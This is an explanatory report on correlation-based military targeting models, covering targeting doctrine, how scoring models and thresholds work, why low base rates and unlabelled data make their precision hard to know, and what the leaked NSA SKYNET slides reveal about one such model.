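# Correlation-based military targeting models and how far commanders understand their outputs

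## How intelligence becomes a target and where statistical models enter

Correlation-based military targeting models are computer programs that search surveillance data for statistical patterns and use them to propose people, buildings or objects for attack. A model compares each new case with examples that people have already labelled, such as known weapons stores or known members of an armed group, and scores how closely the case resembles them. Cases that score above a set threshold go forward. The model contains no explanation of why the features and the label go together. Lorries arriving at night may raise a building's score simply because lorries also arrived at night at earlier weapons stores.

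A model of this kind is normally one part of a target-generation system, which proposes possible targets for humans to review. Such a system is a type of decision support system, which is software that informs a human decision without carrying it out. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, reviewed publicly reported uses of these systems, concentrating on the US programme Project Maven, the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the war between Israel and Hamas. They are wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software helps the person who decides, while in many cases they see, it appears to hinder that person.

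Whether it helps depends a good deal on how much the approving officer knows about what a proposal is based on and how often similar proposals turn out to be wrong. The staff who prepared the target have most of that knowledge, where it exists, so this section describes their routine first.

### The intelligence cycle

Intelligence staffs describe their work as a cycle. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* divides it into direction, collection, processing and dissemination. The US version has six steps (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It separates analysis from processing and adds evaluation and feedback, which the U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 2-0, Intelligence* treats as continuous.

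Take an invented case: a two-storey workshop on the edge of a town, where an armed group may be storing attack drones.

Direction starts with the commander, who wants the drone attacks to stop. The intelligence staff turn that aim into a question (where does the group keep its drones?), rank it against their other questions and assign satellites, aircraft and listening stations to it. During collection, a satellite photographs the workshop with two lorries outside at night, and a listening station records a phone call in which a man mentions "deliveries" nearby. To make this material usable during processing, an imagery specialist marks the lorries, a linguist translates the call, and both record the time and place. In the analysis step, an analyst combines the evidence, considers whether the workshop might instead repair farm machinery that farmers bring in after dark, judges that less likely,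 and writes that the building is probably a drone store. During dissemination, the report goes to the people who asked for it, including the targeting staff.

This arrangement is weakest at handling large volumes of data. *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield* (Convery, 2025), which the US research corporation MITRE first issued in 2021, cites Robert Cardillo, a former director of the US agency for imagery intelligence. Cardillo estimated that working through the next 20 years of commercial satellite imagery by hand would take eight million analysts. Convery wants automation at every step but concedes that faster collection leaves analysts with still more to digest. Using software to find lorries in images therefore creates demand for software that decides which of them matter.

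### The joint targeting cycle

The US armed forces have a second cycle for choosing what to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets it out in six phases. The commander issues objectives and guidance; staffs develop and prioritise targets; they work out which weapons or other means would be effective; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the mission; and staffs assess the result. The phases can overlap. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report of June 2026, the Pentagon revised this doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but the 2018 edition is the latest the public can read. The details below may therefore have changed.

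The two cycles meet in the second phase, during target development, when staff document a possible target's location, the evidence for it and the expected effects of engaging it. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), the joint force that will do the fighting is primarily responsible for this work, and national intelligence agencies support it. The standards cover facilities, individuals, equipment, organisations and "virtual" targets.

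To develop the workshop as a target, targeting specialists first study the group's drones as a system of launch sites, crews, stores and supply roads. They ask how much the system depends on the workshop as a store and how fast the group could replace it. If the workshop seems worth pursuing, they nominate it for development and open an electronic target folder under an identification number. At this basic stage the folder identifies the building and describes its function. In the invented case it holds the satellite picture, the translated call and the analyst's judgement. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* describes the folder as the place where staff show that a building is an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store, and mentions the rules for citing sources in it. Those citations record the provenance of a piece of intelligence,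 meaning where it came from, how old it is, and who or what produced it.

At the intermediate stage, the staff fill the gaps in the folder. Suppose they obtain a week of drone video and add the building's dimensions, its daily traffic, and a note that a clinic 80 metres away is on the no-strike list, which records places protected by the law of war or the commander's rules. Once the folder passes the command's quality control, the workshop goes on the list of candidate targets.

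Two checks follow. Vetting tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate and current, and validation tests whether attacking it is lawful and serves the commander's aims.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 doctrine makes vetting optional. A commander can ask the intelligence agencies for their view of a target when the risk of mistaking its function is high or when civilians may share the site. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because that would overload the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky cases. An unfavourable reply is meant to make the uncertainty clear. It does not bind the commander, who still bears the risk of the strike.

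A board normally validates targets, with military lawyers advising. It checks whether attacking the workshop would comply with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. If so, the workshop goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list with conditions, such as no attack while the clinic is open. One of the force's components, probably the air component, then nominates it for a given period, and the commander approves a ranked list that includes it. For targets that get this far, specialists add the exact aimpoints, the choice of weapon and an estimate of harm to civilians and their property.

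By this point, most of what the staff have added to the folder depends on an early judgment that the site is probably a drone store. The lawyer's advice and the harm estimate both rely on it. Vetting is the step for rechecking that judgment, but the commander may skip it.

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, in which staff have time to develop a target. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that come up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. If someone sees men loading drones onto a lorry, for example, the same general standards of rigour apply, but the staff may act with less detail. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, which leaves much to judgement. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted a warning, printed in bold in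 the 2016 standards, that careless target development can in extreme cases bring "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

### Patterns in place of identities

The practice of attacking people because they fit a pattern predates current software. From about 2008, the CIA carried out "signature strikes" in its drone campaign in Pakistan, and later in Yemen. Unlike "personality strikes", which targeted known individuals, signature strikes targeted people whose names officials did not know but whose behaviour matched a "signature" that analysts associated with militants, such as travelling in an armed convoy or gathering at a suspect compound. The US government did not publish a full list of signatures, so outsiders could not test how well they separated fighters from armed civilians in regions where many men carry guns. Human analysts inferred that people were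 militants because they resembled others whom the analysts had counted as fighters, and scoring models now apply the same form of inference at scale.

### What the software does

Computers have helped with targeting for decades, mostly by following rules that people wrote. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. They reserve the term AI for techniques that extract statistical patterns from large datasets. An engineer can explain why fuel appears in the range formula, whereas a fitting procedure sets a trained model's weights without anyone choosing them individually.

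The term "AI" is too broad to be much use here. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a criticism of one type of military system often does not apply to another, and they sort systems by function. Four functions matter for targeting, and each relies on correlation in a different sense.

The most familiar use of these models is detecting objects in images. A computer-vision model, trained on labelled pictures, marks vehicles, aircraft or weapons in new ones. It relies on a correlation between arrangements of pixels and a word such as "lorry". An analyst can check the result by looking at the same picture, if the picture is good, but cannot see from it whether the lorry carries drones. Face recognition is similar and compares a face with stored photographs. The company Clearview AI, which offered its system to Ukraine, says it has ten billion images, two billion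 of them from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues regard the system's reliability as unclear. Even a correct match supplies only a name, not evidence of what the person does.

Scoring people or places relies entirely on correlation. The model combines features of the workshop, such as night traffic and the phones that visit it, into one number for its resemblance to earlier drone stores. In the simplest case, this number is a weighted sum. The data do not show whether a place is a drone store or a person is a fighter, so the model infers this from the features that accompanied earlier cases. An analyst cannot detect a mistake from the number alone and has to find other evidence. Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used to rate people in Gaza, is the best-known example of such a model.

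Systems that fuse and rank reports combine learned models with explicit rules. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the US data company Palantir, which brings together data from satellites, radars, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Learned models pick out objects and names, and the platform alerts users when a condition they have set is met. Joining two reports because they concern the same place at the same hour is closer to matching records than to statistical correlation, and an officer who asked for an alert whenever three lorries stop at the workshop can state that rule exactly. But the rule is applied to the output of a vision model, so errors in that output carry over to the alerts. When such a platform ranks candidates, the order may come from a learned score or a hand-written formula, and the list on the screen can look the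 same in both cases. The US military's Maven Smart System is a platform of this kind.

Fusion can also lead a system to count the same evidence twice. Under the revised US doctrine, as NDTV quotes it, AI is expected to compare data from several platforms "to corroborate veracity of collected information". But two sources corroborate each other only if they are independent. If two reports about the workshop both come from the one intercepted call, counting them separately raises confidence without adding evidence. Provenance records can reveal this error by showing that the reports share a source.

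Finally, some software uses large language models to answer questions in natural language. These models produce text by predicting, from vast amounts of earlier text, which words are likely to come next, so the correlations are primarily between words. Vendors advertise them for briefings and reports, and Palantir claims that MetaConstellation's users can ask in plain English for clarification of its outputs. Wood and colleagues complain, however, that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. If an officer asks why the workshop is on the list, a fluent answer may fit the records in the folder without describing the computation that put the workshop there. Newer tools are "agentic", meaning they carry out a series of steps, such as searching and comparing, without a fresh instruction for each. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*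 (Tucker, 2026) reports on one such tool and on persistent concerns about how to govern software agents.

### Proposals and weapons

A target-generation system only proposes targets. A person has to accept the proposal, and someone else usually carries out the attack. The system is therefore not an autonomous weapon under the common definition, which Nadibaidze and colleagues use: a weapon system that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention.

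The line between human and machine decisions is harder to draw in practice than on paper. In a US Army trial in 2020, Convery reports, AI-enabled and autonomous tools cut the time from sensor to shooter from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The software identified and located the targets and a human made the decision to approve them, but 20 seconds leaves little time to check anything. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons are already capable of full autonomy and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. The April 2026 doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV, but also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

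Automation bias and opacity can both cause problems while a human is in the loop. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A system is opaque, or a "black box", when its users cannot tell how it reached a given output. Either problem can occur without the other, since staff can trust a simple written rule too much or handle an opaque model with scepticism and care. In practice, opacity probably makes automation bias worse because it makes outputs harder to check.

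Convery's remedy for distrust shows how easily the bias could set in. He proposes that analysts compare their findings with the machine's in peacetime, and he expects that as the machine proves reliable "the general need to question those results will subside". That is sensible while conditions stay as they were during the comparison. But if an armed group learns to move its drones by day, the machine's results may become less reliable after analysts have stopped questioning them.

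### Four things a commander might understand

"Understanding the system" can mean at least four things, and much of the argument about AI in targeting runs them together.

1. The data: what went into this proposal, with its provenance.
2. The general logic: what the model's builders trained it to predict, from which examples, and with what kinds of features.
3. The measured reliability: how often proposals of this sort have proved correct, and under what conditions somebody measured that.
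4. The reason for one particular output: what put this workshop above the threshold when the one next door stayed below it.

A person can have any of these without the others. Convery points out that people trust satellite navigation without seeing the thousands of calculations behind it, because it performs reliably every day. They know that it is reliable but not why it produces a particular output, and that is enough because a driver soon notices when the device is wrong. Targeting staffs seldom learn of errors so quickly. Doctrine treats the assessment after a strike as a matter of effectiveness, and a burnt-out workshop looks much the same from above whether it held drones or tractor parts.

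Knowing the evidence for a particular target is different from knowing how reliable the model is. A commander might read every item in the target folder on a workshop without learning that the model does badly on rural buildings, or might know the model's good average record without knowing that the workshop's score depended on one mistranslated phone call.

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. But the relevant person may be an engineer, and the commander who approves the workshop as a target may never meet one. In a large staff, the analysts who built the target folder know the data best, and the developers, often contractors, know the model's general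 logic. Whoever ran the tests knows how reliable the model is, if anyone tested it on cases like this one. Possibly nobody on the staff knows why the model gave the workshop its particular score.

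## What a statistical score can say about a person or a place

The general procedure behind such scores is simple to describe, even when nobody on the staff can trace why the workshop got its score. The worked examples below, on buildings and people, use invented numbers.

### From labelled examples to a score

The developers start with 400 buildings whose function is already known, of which 200 are drone stores and 200 are ordinary buildings. They describe each one by the same measurements, or features. This model has only two: the number of lorries that stop at the building at night in a week, and the number of phones detected there that have also been detected at a drone launch site.

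A fitting program then finds a weight for each feature. It starts with arbitrary weights, scores all 400 buildings, and measures how far the scores lie from the labels (1 for a store, 0 for anything else). It nudges the weights in whichever direction reduces the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. Suppose it ends with this sum:

z = −4 + 0.5 × (night lorries) + 1.2 × (phones)

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts z to a score between 0 and 1. The workshop has four night lorries and two such phones, so z is 0.4 and the score is 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the workshop goes forward. So does a farm machinery repair yard at harvest time, with eight night lorries and one such phone. The phone belongs to a mechanic whose brother is in the armed group. The yard scores 0.77 because the sum counts a lorry carrying a broken baler the same as one full of drones. Real models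 may have millions of weights and combine features in ways too complex to write on one line, but they learn in the same way, by adjusting weights until the scores fit the labels.

The workshop's score of 0.60 means that its chance of being a drone store is about 0.15%, assuming that stores and ordinary buildings in the town resemble those in the training set. The chance is far below 60% because half of the training buildings were stores, whereas perhaps one building in 1,000 in the town is. Developers can recalibrate a model by rescaling its scores to match observed frequencies. The scores can then be read as probabilities, but the model is no better at telling stores from repair yards. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, proves this for any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. The paper is about tools that US courts use to predict violent reoffending, but the proof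 is general.

People choose the threshold, and Israeli officers set the one for Lavender, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), which relies here on press reports. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Barcelona institute for Mediterranean studies, notes that the threshold for positive identification affects how discriminating a campaign is. Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, argues that human intervention in Gaza seems to have widened the definition of a target when it should have questioned it. His evidence comes largely from press interviews with Israeli intelligence personnel. The argument is also in tension with his broader claim that AI removes people from the decision, since an officer who lowers a threshold is deciding about thousands of people at once.

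### How often a flagged person is a member

An officer looking at a flagged name needs to know the model's precision, the share of the people it puts forward who really are members. Developers more often start from two other numbers: the detection rate, which is the share of true members that the model flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of everyone else that it flags. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects these to precision through the base rate:

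precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate.

In a hypothetical territory of 500,000 adults, 30,000 belong to an armed group, so the base rate b is 6%. A model flags 80% of the members and 2% of everyone else, which is 24,000 members and 9,400 of the other 470,000 people. Its precision is 24,000 out of 33,400, or 72%. More than one in four people on the list are therefore wrongly flagged, even with a false positive rate of 2%.

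| Invented case | True cases | Detection rate | False positive rate | True cases flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, strict threshold | 30,000 | 80% | 2% | 24,000 | 9,400 | 72% |
| Membership, looser threshold | 30,000 | 90% | 6% | 27,000 | 28,200 | 49% |
| A role that 300 people hold | 300 | 80% | 0.1% | 240 | 500 | 32% |

If the staff loosen the threshold because the commander wants more targets, precision across the whole list falls to 49%. It is much lower among the 21,800 people this adds, of whom only 3,000, or about one in seven, are members.

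The last row shows a model for identifying people in a specific role, such as leading a drone crew. Its false positive rate is twenty times lower than the strict membership model's, but two out of three of its flags are still wrong because only 300 people in a population of half a million have that role.

Accuracy can be misleading here, because a model that flagged nobody would correctly classify 94% of the people in the invented territory. The 90% accuracy that journalists have reported for Lavender means little unless we know what it is a percentage of.

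Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A base rate of 6% is odds of 6 to 94. The odds after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is d divided by f, or how many times more often the model flags a member than a non-member. It is 40 for the strict membership model and 15 for the looser one.

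Pollanen uses this form to calculate how strong a tool must be. For half its flags to be correct, the tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 at a base rate of 3%, and 99 at a base rate of 1%. For the role that 300 people hold, it needs a ratio close to 1,700, so the invented model's ratio of 800 is far too low. Pollanen puts the ratios of existing court tools at between 2 and 6. Those tools rely on criminal and administrative records, and a military model may have much richer data, so their performance doesn't show how well Lavender performs. The required ratios still apply because they follow from arithmetic alone, and they apply to a human analyst's judgement as much as to software.

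Developers often report AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. AUC does not account for the base rate, which is the share of true cases in the population. In Pollanen's illustration, when a model has an AUC of 0.70, roughly 70% of the cases it flags are true if the base rate is 50%, 25% if it is 10%, and 10% if it is 3%.

People who build detectors can overlook the effect of a low base rate. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model for spotting malicious computer commands. Its developers got far more false alarms than they expected and only later traced the problem to the low base rate of malicious commands. They chose to accept many false alarms, and let analysts sift them, rather than miss an attack. That makes sense when a false alarm takes an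 analyst ten minutes to check. A targeting staff could reason the same way about a list of buildings to photograph again, but not about a list of people to attack.

### When nobody is confirmed innocent

The calculations so far assumed that the false positive rate was known. To measure it, developers need data on people confirmed to be non-members. Intelligence services keep files on suspects but have little reason to collect such cases, so everyone else is unlabelled.

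Positive-unlabelled learning methods are designed for data of this kind. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) compares such data to medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but not those a patient is free of. A patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. Similarly, an unlabelled person is either a non-member or a member whom nobody has identified.

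In one common technique, the program first picks out the unlabelled people who look least like the known members and treats them as non-members. It then trains an ordinary model to separate these people from the known members. Other methods start by treating all the unlabelled people as non-members, then correct for the labelling errors this causes.

Human Rights Watch reports that a senior officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool of this type in a 2023 talk. The organisation believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology, and says the process relies largely on guesswork. That verdict on the method is too sweeping, since it is commonly used in advertising and medicine and can rank cases well. Its weakness is that users have great difficulty finding out how often it is wrong.

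Suppose the army in the invented territory knows of 6,000 members, and its model flags 33,400 people. The developers keep some of the known members out of the training data, and the model flags 80% of them. This gives an estimate of the detection rate but not of precision, which also depends on how many members there are in total. Bekker and Davis explain that this total cannot be determined from the data without further assumptions, because a small number of labels may mean that the group is small or that most of its members remain undiscovered. The developers would observe the same things whether the group had 30,000 members or 15,000. With 30,000, the list would contain 24,000 members and precision would be 72%. With 15,000, it would contain 12,000 and precision would be 36%.

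An independent estimate of the group's size would help, but the calculation would still need a second assumption, that the known members are a random sample of all members. This is hard to believe in intelligence work, because the army is more likely to know of members who are senior, who were captured, or who were careless with their phones. If the model catches 80% of those members but only 40% of the other 24,000, the list contains 14,400 members, and its precision is 43% rather than the 72% the developers calculated.

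The research on these methods is less reassuring than its volume suggests. Saunders and Freitas (2022), in *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, reviewed 51 papers that proposed such methods. In 42 of them, the researchers took a fully labelled dataset, hid some of the labels for training, and tested the model against the true answers. This gives exact error rates, but only for data whose true labels were already known. Only five of the 51 papers reported precision. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, built the first common benchmark for these methods and found that many rely on confirmed negative cases, which real users would not have, to choose between versions of a model. No method was best on every dataset. Wang and colleagues offer a way to pick the version with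 the best AUC without knowing the base rate, but AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, so precision remains unknown.

The direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of the people the model flags. Saunders and Freitas regard checks of this sort as the ideal. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate a precision of 72% to within about four or five percentage points. But establishing the truth about each of the 400 is difficult. Investigators would need evidence that the model had not already used, and they would have to be able to conclude that someone is not a member, which a search for incriminating material seldom allows.

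If a staff did have such results, they could show them to the officer instead of a bare score. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, recommend this kind of wording for military decision support. In a warning of unrest, for example, they prefer saying that unrest followed in 90% of the past cases with certain indicators to saying that there is a 90% chance of an uprising. For the workshop, the display might read: "Of 400 buildings with similar scores that we checked, 288 were drone stores."

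### What the features and labels stand for

Night lorries and phone contacts are proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for what the army wants to know. Human Rights Watch takes several possible proxies from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, about a "target machine" that closely resembles Lavender. They include a person's social connections, being in a chat group with a suspected militant, and repeatedly changing phone or address. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that nobody without access to Lavender can fully know which features it uses.

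A phone is a proxy for a person. Staff may have an accurate record of a phone's locations and calls but attribute that record to the wrong man because he sold the phone, lent it to a cousin or shares it with his family. The model's score for the phone may still be reasonable, and testing the model on phone records would not reveal the mistaken link to the man.

The labels can also be wrong, or mean something other than what the user supposes. Human Rights Watch points out that the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups" and has detained people merely for belonging to such groups. It does not claim to know whether Lavender was trained on labels this broad. If it was, the model would have learned to flag people who resemble members of those groups. In the invented territory, suppose that a third of the group's 30,000 members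 are clerks, teachers and other civilian employees, and that the model flags them as readily as the fighters. Its precision is still 72% for members, but 48% for fighters.

Labels can also come from the model's own output. If staff add people to the file of known members because the model scored them highly, the next round of training will use the model's earlier guesses as if they were facts.

A statistical score directly measures only how closely a person or place resembles known military targets, not the reason for the resemblance or the legal status of the person or place. For example, a man in a chat group with six known fighters may be a fighter, a relative, or the person who collects the neighbourhood's payments for a shared generator. Being in such a group correlates with membership of the armed organisation in general, but this would lead to the right conclusion about him only if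 he is a fighter. Knowing why he is in the group would tell the staff which explanation is correct, but it might not settle his legal status, because a clerk who works for the organisation could still be a civilian. A building's status depends on its use at the time of the attack, so a label that was correct in March may be out of date by June. A high score does not settle these questions, and the legal rule in cases of doubt is to presume that a person is a civilian.

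Correlations also change when people's lives do. Probasco and colleagues recall that models that predicted shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020 as the pandemic altered habits, and they warn that operators cannot always see such a decline. War changes habits much more. Human Rights Watch (2024) noted in a news release that ten months of fighting had displaced virtually all of Gaza's residents. A fighter may change his phone and address often to avoid surveillance, but a displaced family does the same because it has lost its home and has nowhere to charge a battery.

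A calculation that Pollanen made for a different purpose shows how much this could matter. He models a tool that checks ten yes-or-no risk markers and flags anyone with enough of them. In one group, each marker appears in 15% of the people who will not offend. In a second group, heavier policing has raised this to 35%. Among people who will offend, the markers are equally common in both groups. The false positive rate rises from 1.1% in the first group to 14.8% in the second, and precision, at a base rate of 3%, falls from 64% to 11%. The model is simplified, and Pollanen relies on it for the direction of the effect, not its exact size. He compares two groups at one time, but displacement could have the same effect on a single population from one month to the next, if fighters behave as before while everyone else begins to show more of the markers.

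When conditions change, the usual response is to retrain the model on new data. This requires labels from the new conditions, which arrive slowly. Meanwhile, an armed group has reason to stop doing whatever it thinks the army is watching for.

### When two sources agree

Two reports about a workshop that come from the same intercepted call should count as one piece of evidence. Bayes' rule shows how large an error staff make by counting them twice.

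In the invented territory, a person picked at random has a 6% chance of being a member. Suppose two indicators each have a likelihood ratio of 10, meaning each is ten times as common among members as among others. The first raises the odds of membership from 6:94 to 60:94, a probability of 39%. If the second is independent of the first, it multiplies the odds by 10 again, to 600:94, a probability of 86%.

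Two indicators are "independent" here if, among members and separately among non-members, the presence of one does not make the other more likely. A pattern of calls and a pattern of movements may not be independent if both come from the same phone. If the phone belongs to a fighter's brother, who lives with him and runs errands for him, both indicators will appear together although the brother is not a member. If the second indicator appears almost every time the first does, among members and non-members alike, it adds almost nothing, and the probability stays near 39%. If the indicators overlap only partly, so that among people who show the first, the second is twice as common in members as in non-members, the probability rises only to 56%.

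All of these cases would look the same to the staff, who would see two indicators in agreement on the screen. To measure how much the indicators overlap, they would need to know how often the second appears among innocent people who show the first. They could not calculate this rate directly from data without confirmed innocents, which is again the problem of unlabelled cases.

A human check can also count the same evidence twice. An analyst reviewing a flagged man's file may see that he phoned a known fighter and take the call as confirmation of the score. If the model had already counted that call, the analyst has learned nothing new about the man. An informant's report would be new evidence, unless the informant came forward because soldiers had been asking about the man. Probasco and colleagues describe a related problem in which one sensor floods the data stream from a particular area,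 leading both people and computers to give it too much weight.

### Whether prediction needs causes

If a statistical rule predicts better than human analysts do, its lack of an explanation may not matter to a commander. Insurers price policies without knowing why any particular driver crashes. The analysts who chose targets for signature strikes also reasoned from patterns, and they did so without a measured error rate.

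A large body of research supports this objection. It goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared predictions from statistical rules with clinicians' judgements in 1954. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the story and tries to explain Meehl's result. An early case came from Illinois in the 1920s, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors and compared the totals with two prison psychiatrists' forecasts. One psychiatrist was right about 30% of the men he expected to violate parole, and the other was right about 51%. Burgess's count was also right about 51%, and it gave a forecast for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

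Later reviews found the same pattern across many fields. In 2000, Grove and colleagues examined 136 comparisons between mechanical rules and clinicians. The rules were clearly better in 46%, the two were about equal in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues examined 48 comparisons, and the corresponding figures were 52%, 38% and 10%. An armed force that replaced a careful statistical rule with unaided intuition would probably do worse on the same question with the same data.

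Recht argues that the result almost follows from how the contest is set up. The question has a few possible answers, the clinician and the statistical rule get the same machine-readable data, and the judges score their average performance. Among people whose data are identical, the best forecast is then the rate at which the outcome occurs in that group. If the future resembles the past, a rule based on counts of past cases will come close to that rate without any causal knowledge, and a clinician with the same data has little room to improve on it.

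Targeting meets some of these conditions some of the time. Analysts often have information that the model lacks, and this can matter even where the model does well overall. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. At most levels of a standard risk score, doctors' decisions about whom to admit still predicted which of the patients with the same score would suffer serious harm. But the doctors could examine their patients, so an officer who sees only the data that went into the score is in a much weaker position.

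Relying on a score also requires that the future resemble the past and that someone find out whether the predictions were right. Burgess could learn which men violated parole, but an army that kills a man because of his score may never learn whether he was a member, and it learns even less about the people it did not flag. Alur and colleagues restrict their analysis to problems in which the prediction does not change the outcome. That would include membership of an armed group at the moment of scoring but exclude future behaviour, since people who notice what attracts attacks will change what they do.

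A model that often guesses correctly can still give inaccurate probabilities. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024), which discusses the same research in medicine, notes that the accuracy of yes-or-no diagnoses is weak evidence for the accuracy of the probabilities behind them. Commanders need those probabilities to weigh civilian deaths against military gain.

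Causal knowledge becomes useful when conditions change. An analyst who understands that fighters change phones to avoid tracking can predict, before any new data arrive, that phone changes will stop distinguishing fighters once the whole population is on the move. The analyst could not predict this from a rule fitted to last year's data alone, but even with causal knowledge may still be unable to say who is a member. Recht concedes that the clinician and the statistician are both stuck when new cases are completely unlike earlier ones.

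The objection holds well for recognising tanks in clear images, where an analyst can check the answer against the picture, and for deciding which of 5,000 buildings a drone should look at next, where a mistake wastes an hour of flying. It holds poorly for naming members of an armed group in a displaced population, where it is doubtful what the labels mean and there are few reliable ways to discover errors.

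Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A table shows that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will ignore the table. Similarly, a targeting analyst might know that the workshop changed hands last week. Meehl accepted that experts notice such things, but said someone should count how often their exceptions turn out to be right. An armed force could record each time an analyst overruled a score. It would still have to find out afterwards whether the analyst was right, which is as hard as checking the model's flags.

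## What leaked slides, technical talks and test results show

Armed forces seldom publish tests of their targeting models, so outsiders depend on a few documents that leaked or were released for another purpose. None of them gives the precision of a model in use, but they contain some detail about the examples, comparison groups and thresholds behind the models.

### Searching phone records for couriers

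The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) gives the fullest account of such a model. Researchers at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, wrote its 20 slides in June 2012, and Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked them. The researchers had the phone details of a few couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and wanted to find more. They searched about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan.

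The search used metadata, which records a phone's calls and movements but not what was said. A courier who had never phoned a known suspect could still score highly, because the search did not follow chains of calls from suspects.

The researchers mention 80 features but describe few of them. One is the number of mobile network cells a phone connects to, because the known couriers travelled more than most people. A second set of slides, which The Intercept published on the same day, describes the wider SKYNET system and shows more of what the NSA looked for: regular trips between particular places, phones that only receive calls, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and phones that people often switch off. The courier model was one component of that system. Others were searches an analyst could state in words, such as who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month.

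The researchers averaged the known couriers' features into one profile and scored every phone by its distance from that profile. They then tried a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (did this phone connect to more than 30 cells this month?) that separates couriers from other people in the training data. The fitting program builds each tree from a different random part of the data, and a phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. An engineer can follow any one tree but can't reduce the combined score to a short rule.

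The researchers had only seven known courier phones, each identified by its number and SIM card. They trained the model on six, scored the seventh, and repeated this until they had left out each phone once. For comparison, they drew 100,000 random Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. They set the threshold so that the model missed half the couriers, and measured the share of random phones that scored above it. They call this share the false alarm rate, also known as the false positive rate.

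| Method | False alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Distance from the average courier | 20% | not given | not given |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest with extra training phones | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The last two columns come from a ranking of all 55 million phones.

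Error rates depended heavily on which phones the researchers compared the couriers with. In early experiments with the average profile, the miss rate and the false alarm rate were equal, at somewhere between 10% and 20%. Performance became "much worse" when the researchers used only phones like those they meant to search, which had appeared in Pakistan and not outside the two countries. The same method then missed half the couriers and raised false alarms on 20% of the comparison phones.

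Seven phones are also too few to measure a miss rate. If a model finds four of seven couriers, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 18% to 90%. The lowest false alarm rate, 0.008%, amounts to eight phones in 100,000. The researchers also reported the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by each left-out courier's place in the ranking. It was about 1/10 for the first random forest and 1/14 for the second, so by this measure the extra training phones made the model slightly worse. A single courier in second place, with the other six far down the list, would produce a score of about 1/14.

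The extra phones came from NSA reports that contained the word "courier", and the researchers kept the mobile numbers whose travel looked "interesting". But a number in such a report might belong to a courier, the courier's landlord, or someone an analyst was trying to rule out. Choosing phones for their travel also made the model more likely to treat travel as a sign that someone was a courier. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* (Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci, 2020) warns against a similar remedy for scarce examples, adding names from watch lists, because the lists contain many people who are not threats and a model trained on them reproduces the mistake.

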